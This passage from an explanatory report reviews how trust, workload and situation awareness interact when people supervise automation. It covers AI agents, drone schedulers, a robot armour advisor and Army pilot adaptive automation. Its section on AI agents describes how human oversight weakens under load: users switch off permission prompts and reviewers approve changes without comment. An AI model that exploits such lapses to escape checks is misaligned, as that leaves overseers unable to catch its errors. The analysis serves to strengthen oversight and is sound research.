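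None of the experiments described so far tested this. In the closest measurements, human involvement mostly helped. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by Shao and others in which people and agents did better together than agents did alone, although with simulated users, poor communication increased the number of steps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) cites CowPilot, a web agent that performed better when it could ask a person for help after getting stuck. Those interventions came when the agent needed help, so they don't show what would happen if someone interrupted every two minutes.

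Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have improved over those months and needed less help, so these figures don't show that the earlier interventions made its work worse. The company also argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such approvals could waste users' effort without making the agent's work any worse.

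Researchers can rerun a task without the intervention more easily with an AI agent than in a railway control room, because they can save the agent's files and conversation at the moment someone intervenes. They would need many runs with and without the intervention, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

### The loop with agents in it

Researchers have measured parts of Clare's loop with AI agents, but much of it still rests on pumps, drones and trains.

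| Link | Evidence from AI agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Less trust, more intervention | People say they check less after repeated success | Trust ratings alongside a record of interventions |
| More intervention, more workload | Timed permission prompts | Workload over a full day's work |
| More workload, less awareness | Fewer refusals after many prompts, and thinner review as load rises | A direct test of what the person knew |
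| Less awareness, worse results | People miss faults they don't recognise | Lasting harm to real projects |
| Worse results, less trust | Visible failures bring back scrutiny, according to interviews | Trust followed over weeks |

Supervision of AI agents differs most from the loop in how people behave when overloaded. In Clare's loop, the operator intervenes more as things get worse. But the company's reviewers wrote no more comments than before when their load doubled, and many users who get constant prompts turn them off. Once overloaded, people seem to intervene less, which reduces their workload but leaves more of the agent's mistakes uncorrected.

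Faults that reviewers miss could create a different reinforcing loop, because each later fix is another pull request for the same reviewers to read. He et al. estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new AI-written ones. They also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature within two weeks. This counts against such a loop, at least for faults that show up that quickly.

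## Experiments that try to break the loop

If every link in Clare's loop holds, weakening any one of them should slow the loop. Suppose a loss of ten points of trust leads to a further loss of eight after one pass, then 6.4, and so on, for a total of fifty. If a better display halves the strength of one link, the losses shrink to ten, four, 1.6 and so on, for a total of about seventeen. A designer may therefore not have to fix every link, but her change does have to weaken the link it targets rather than strengthen it.

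### Changing trust before the mission

Clare used priming to try to change how much people trusted the scheduler before they ran a mission with it. After training, 16 of the 48 participants read six favourable quotes from earlier users, who had found the scheduler fast, intuitive and smart. Another 16 read six complaints, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then ran two 20-minute missions with the four vehicles and rated their trust every two minutes.

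Clare's computer model of operators working with the scheduler predicted that they would cover 68.6 per cent of the map after complaints, 62.7 per cent after no quotes and 60.3 per cent after praise. The scheduler searched imperfectly, so operators who doubted it should correct it more and cover more of the map. A reader of Clare's loop might instead expect praise to help, since trusting operators should interfere less.

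During the missions, people who had read the praise gave trust ratings 15 per cent higher than people who had read nothing, and 24 per cent higher than people who had read complaints. People who had read complaints didn't trust the scheduler significantly less than people who had read nothing. By the end of the experiment, the three groups trusted the scheduler about equally and had covered about the same amount of the map.

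Clare then looked separately at the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. Among these gamers, those who had read praise trusted the scheduler 35 per cent more than those who had read complaints, and covered 10 per cent less of the map. The gamers who had read complaints also marked more search areas, asked for new plans more often and spent less time on each plan, but they were not significantly busier.

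*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) presents this as evidence that gamers tend to overtrust automation and that lowering their trust improved their performance. If so, the gamers intervened too little, and encouraging them to trust the scheduler would have made their performance worse.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The comparison involves only eleven people, five who had read complaints and six who had read praise. Clare divided the participants into gamers and others after the experiment. A difference in coverage this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The test also counts each person's two missions as separate evidence.

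The 10 per cent also doesn't show that reading complaints helped, because reading praise may have made the other group do worse. Gamers who had read complaints trusted the scheduler about as much as gamers who had read nothing, so most of the difference in trust came from the praise.

Most of the participants, 30 people, rarely or never played games. The quotes changed their trust but not their behaviour or results, so there was no sign of a link from trust to intervention in this group.

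The complaints may also have led to serious errors. In 14 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or fired when the orders didn't allow it, and in 11 of those the operator had read complaints. Operators who had read complaints were also slower than those who had read praise to answer two of the chat questions, by 61 per cent in the fifth minute and 46 per cent in the eleventh. Three other tests of response speed showed no difference.

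Clare thinks these operators had less spare attention and so missed or misunderstood their orders. That would fit the loop, in which lower trust leads to more mental demand and poorer awareness. Their utilisation was no higher, though, so any extra work was mental rather than time spent using the interface. Map coverage alone would not capture mistakes in following orders, which are the errors that matter most in a mission with an armed drone.

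Clare's experiment also tested the last link in the loop, in which poor results lower trust. Participants saw a graph of their map coverage next to a line that supposedly showed how earlier users had done. The line ended at about 53 per cent for half of the participants and about 77 per cent for the other half. Clare expected people who saw the higher line to think the system was doing badly, trust the scheduler less and intervene more.

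Instead, their confidence in their own performance was 30 per cent lower, and 79 per cent wrote about feeling pressure or frustration, compared with 13 per cent of those with the low line. Their trust in the scheduler, their interventions and their coverage didn't differ significantly. Under Lee and Moray's rule, lower self-confidence should make people hand over more work to the automation, so it might even have weakened the loop. The groups weren't perfectly matched, since the one with the low line happened to include more people who gamed frequently.

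Priming shifts trust in the same direction however well the automation is working. Forsey-Smerek (2022), in *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, tested a method better suited to calibration, giving 64 participants cues when a change in the task or surroundings should have changed how much they trusted the automation. Participants generally called the cues helpful but not necessary, and found them less useful when they appeared too often. Problems with running the experiment prevented a firm conclusion about whether the cues improved calibration. Participants' mistaken mental models of the automation did affect calibration, so a cue to trust the system less may not help someone who misunderstands what it does.

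### Letting operators set the prompts

In the original replanning experiment, frequent prompts to consider new plans raised workload and worsened performance. An obvious remedy is to let operators choose how often the prompts appear. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* tested this with three starting intervals between prompts. Most operators changed the interval, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of the starting one.

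The starting interval still affected how well the missions went, so designers can't pick an arbitrary default and expect operators to correct it. The best interval depends on whether the aim is to destroy targets or track them. Since all the operators could adjust the prompts, the experiment doesn't show whether adjustable prompts work better than fixed ones.

An operator's preferred interval may not be good for her. If she distrusts the scheduler, she might want to see its plans more often, and using her preferred interval would then let her overload herself.

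Busy operators might also do the reverse. After Clare's priming experiment, one participant wrote that "if there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust" the scheduler. This seems similar to how the code reviewers approved more changes without comment as their load grew. Trusting the scheduler reduces workload, but it could also let bad plans through. A fair test would compare adjustable prompts with a good fixed interval, and record operators' workload and the quality of the plans they accepted.

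### Deciding how much to explain

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the automation is doing and why. This should improve awareness, but it also gives the operator more to read. Akash, McMahon and colleagues built a controller that tries to balance these effects by changing the display as a person's trust and workload change (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, 2020).

Participants worked online, searching 15 simulated buildings per mission as quickly as they could. Half the buildings contained gunmen. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, but meeting gunmen in it cost another 20. Heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A robot looked inside first and recommended one or the other, and it was right 70 per cent of the time. It had three displays:

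- The basic display gave its finding and its recommendation.
- The middle display added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed.
- The fullest display also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

Someone with only the robot's recommendation should never have worn light armour. When the robot recommended it, there was a 30 per cent chance of gunmen, so following the advice took an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 in heavy armour. Following it was overtrust, but it wasn't foolish, because participants didn't know how often the robot was wrong. The thermal images could change the calculation because they let people check for themselves. The images were more independent evidence about the building than an explanation of the robot's reasoning.

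The controller treats trust and workload as each either high or low. It infers trust from whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to respond. Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to estimate how each state tends to change with the display, the recommendation and whether the robot's last recommendation was right.

After every choice, the controller updates its estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her trust is high, and she then follows the recommendation. In the fitted model, a person with high trust does this 97.9 per cent of the time and a person with low trust 0.3 per cent, so

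Chance that her trust is high = (0.5 × 0.979) ÷ (0.5 × 0.979 + 0.5 × 0.003) = 99.7%

The workload estimate works similarly. In the model, people respond in about 0.7 seconds on average when their workload is low and about 3 seconds when it is high.

The controller then selects the display predicted to waste the least time through bad armour choices and slow decisions. When the researchers weighted these equally, it never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to look at. With 95 per cent of the weight on good choices, it tended to show the images when the person probably trusted the robot highly, so that she would look at them before agreeing with it.

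Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the controller on another 197 people. Always showing the images led to the best armour choices but the slowest responses. On both measures, the adaptive displays fell between the fixed basic display and the fixed full one. One version led to better but slower choices than the fixed middle display. The controller is therefore useful for choosing a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it didn't beat the best fixed display on either measure.

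The controller's trust estimate is also close to a record of the person's last answer, judging by the 99.7 per cent figure. If she rejects the recommendation because she can see a gunman in an image, the controller estimates that her trust is low. If she studies the images carefully, it may estimate that her workload is high. Akash and colleagues also assumed that trust and workload don't affect each other, so their model can't represent Clare's loop, which depends on that connection.

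### Twenty-four Army pilots

Adaptive automation changes how much work it does as the situation or the operator's state changes. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested two ways of designing it (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, 2025). Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging nearly 2,600 flight hours, did four cockpit-like tasks at once: keeping a moving circle on a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and switching off warning lights.

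The software could do any of these tasks with about 80 to 85 per cent accuracy. A model of the tasks estimated the pilot's workload from what was happening on the screen. When the estimate got too high, the software offered to take a task or took one without asking. When the estimate got too low, the software offered the task back or returned it without asking.

Each pilot did a ten-minute session under each of the four combinations of display and handover. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. The opaque display showed only the switches for the tasks. With voluntary handover, the software made suggestions and the pilot decided. With forced handover, the software took tasks and gave them back automatically, and the pilot couldn't overrule it.

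| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task (per cent) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and that an opaque display with voluntary handover was best overall. Their own averages contradict much of this. Pilots with the transparent display scored far higher on projection, although the summary reports better projection with the opaque display. They also did better on the warning lights and on a measure of multitasking, although the summary reports that both got worse. Neither the NASA-TLX nor pilots' ratings during the task differed significantly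 between conditions. The study therefore needs to be corrected or repeated before anyone follows its advice to hide the display by default.

The case for voluntary handover is stronger, since both the averages and the summary show that it improved comprehension. But part of the improvement may be memory, because one comprehension question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and a pilot who had turned on the automation herself would find that easier to answer. Pilots with voluntary handover did worse on perception, perhaps because they looked away from something else to consider each suggestion. They scored much higher on the radio task, but if they let the software answer more of the calls, some of the improvement was due to the software.

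Vogl and colleagues also report that voluntary handover increased trust. Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference, and the only individual measure that did was how long pilots looked at the fuel task while the software was doing it. They looked at it less when handover was voluntary, which the researchers interpret as greater trust. That trust could be well founded, but complacency would produce the same eye-tracking result.

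### Estimating an operator's state without asking

Adaptive automation must detect overload before it can respond to it. Asking the operator about her workload every few minutes adds to her work, so researchers have looked for signs of overload in her behaviour or her body. Vogl and colleagues instead used a task model, explaining that bodily signals are noisy, vary from person to person and depend on the situation. They also recorded heart activity and pupil size, but neither differed significantly between conditions.

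In their paper, a statistical classifier was used to identify which display or type of handover the pilot had, which was already visible on the screen. It was right about 97 per cent of the time using the workload measures, 80 to 83 per cent using the awareness measures and 74 per cent using the trust measures. These figures don't show how accurately it could detect whether the pilot was overloaded, confused or distrustful.

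Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, tested detection more directly. Fifteen people each did twelve trials of a simulated docking with a space station. For 50 seconds they kept the station centred on a camera view. They then had 20 seconds to choose one of two voltage settings, with a recommendation from an automated system and a noisy gauge to check it against. The researchers took one measure of each state from what people were already doing:

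- For trust, they used the time the person took to confirm a voltage.
- For workload, they used how long a light stayed on before the person pressed a button to answer it.
- For situation awareness, they used the share of fuel and distance readings that the person called out on time.

After each trial, participants filled in questionnaires about all three states, and the researchers tried to predict the answers from behavioural measures. These measures alone didn't predict them accurately enough, but the predictions became accurate when the researchers added information about the task or the participant's background.

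This is encouraging, but some of that accuracy may come from differences in difficulty between trials. If people usually report a high workload on hard trials, a model can predict their ratings fairly well without using any information about the individual. Such a model wouldn't help much in detecting an operator who is struggling on an easy trial, which is the case a designer would most like to detect.

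Awareness is even harder to estimate, because the model predicts people's ratings of their own awareness, and people can't account for what they have missed. Kintz and colleagues note that having people call out readings probably measures only perception. A better test would compare the model's estimates with people's answers to questions about the situation while the simulation is frozen.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 10 of 100 checks, and the detector is right 90 per cent of the time whether she is overloaded or not. It would correctly detect 9 overloads and raise 9 false alarms, so half of the software's interventions would interrupt her when she was coping.

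### When the remedy adds surprise and work

O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Adaptive Automation*. They found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators notice and recover from automation failures, although few studies had tested this.

But each change also gives the operator something new to keep track of. If the software takes over the fuel task, she has to notice and stop adjusting the pumps herself. When it gives the task back, she has to notice that too, or nobody will be managing the fuel. She then has to find out how much fuel is in each tank and what the software was about to do, possibly while answering the radio. Pilots in the Army experiment had lower comprehension scores with forced handover, which suggests that pilots can lose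 track in this way.

Asking the operator's permission reduces the surprise but adds a decision. The suggestion arrives when her estimated workload is high, so she has to consider it when she has the least attention to spare, and she gets no help if she ignores it.

Badly chosen thresholds can make the automation repeatedly take and return the same task. Suppose the software takes a task when a pilot's estimated workload goes above 70 and returns it when the estimate falls below 50. The pilot is at 72, and the fuel task accounts for 25 of that. The software takes the task and her workload drops to 47, so it gives the task back and her workload returns to 72. This could continue indefinitely, and each handover adds work that the estimate doesn't include. If the fuel task had accounted for only 15, her workload would have settled at 57 and the software would have kept the task. The gap between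 the thresholds therefore has to be larger than the effect of any task the software might take.

O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation works better when it follows the same etiquette as a human crew member. A considerate copilot wouldn't take the controls during a radio call, or hand them back without telling the pilot. Software could likewise wait for a pause, announce which task it is taking over, and summarise the task's state before handing it back. In an emergency, the software might have to act first and explain afterwards.
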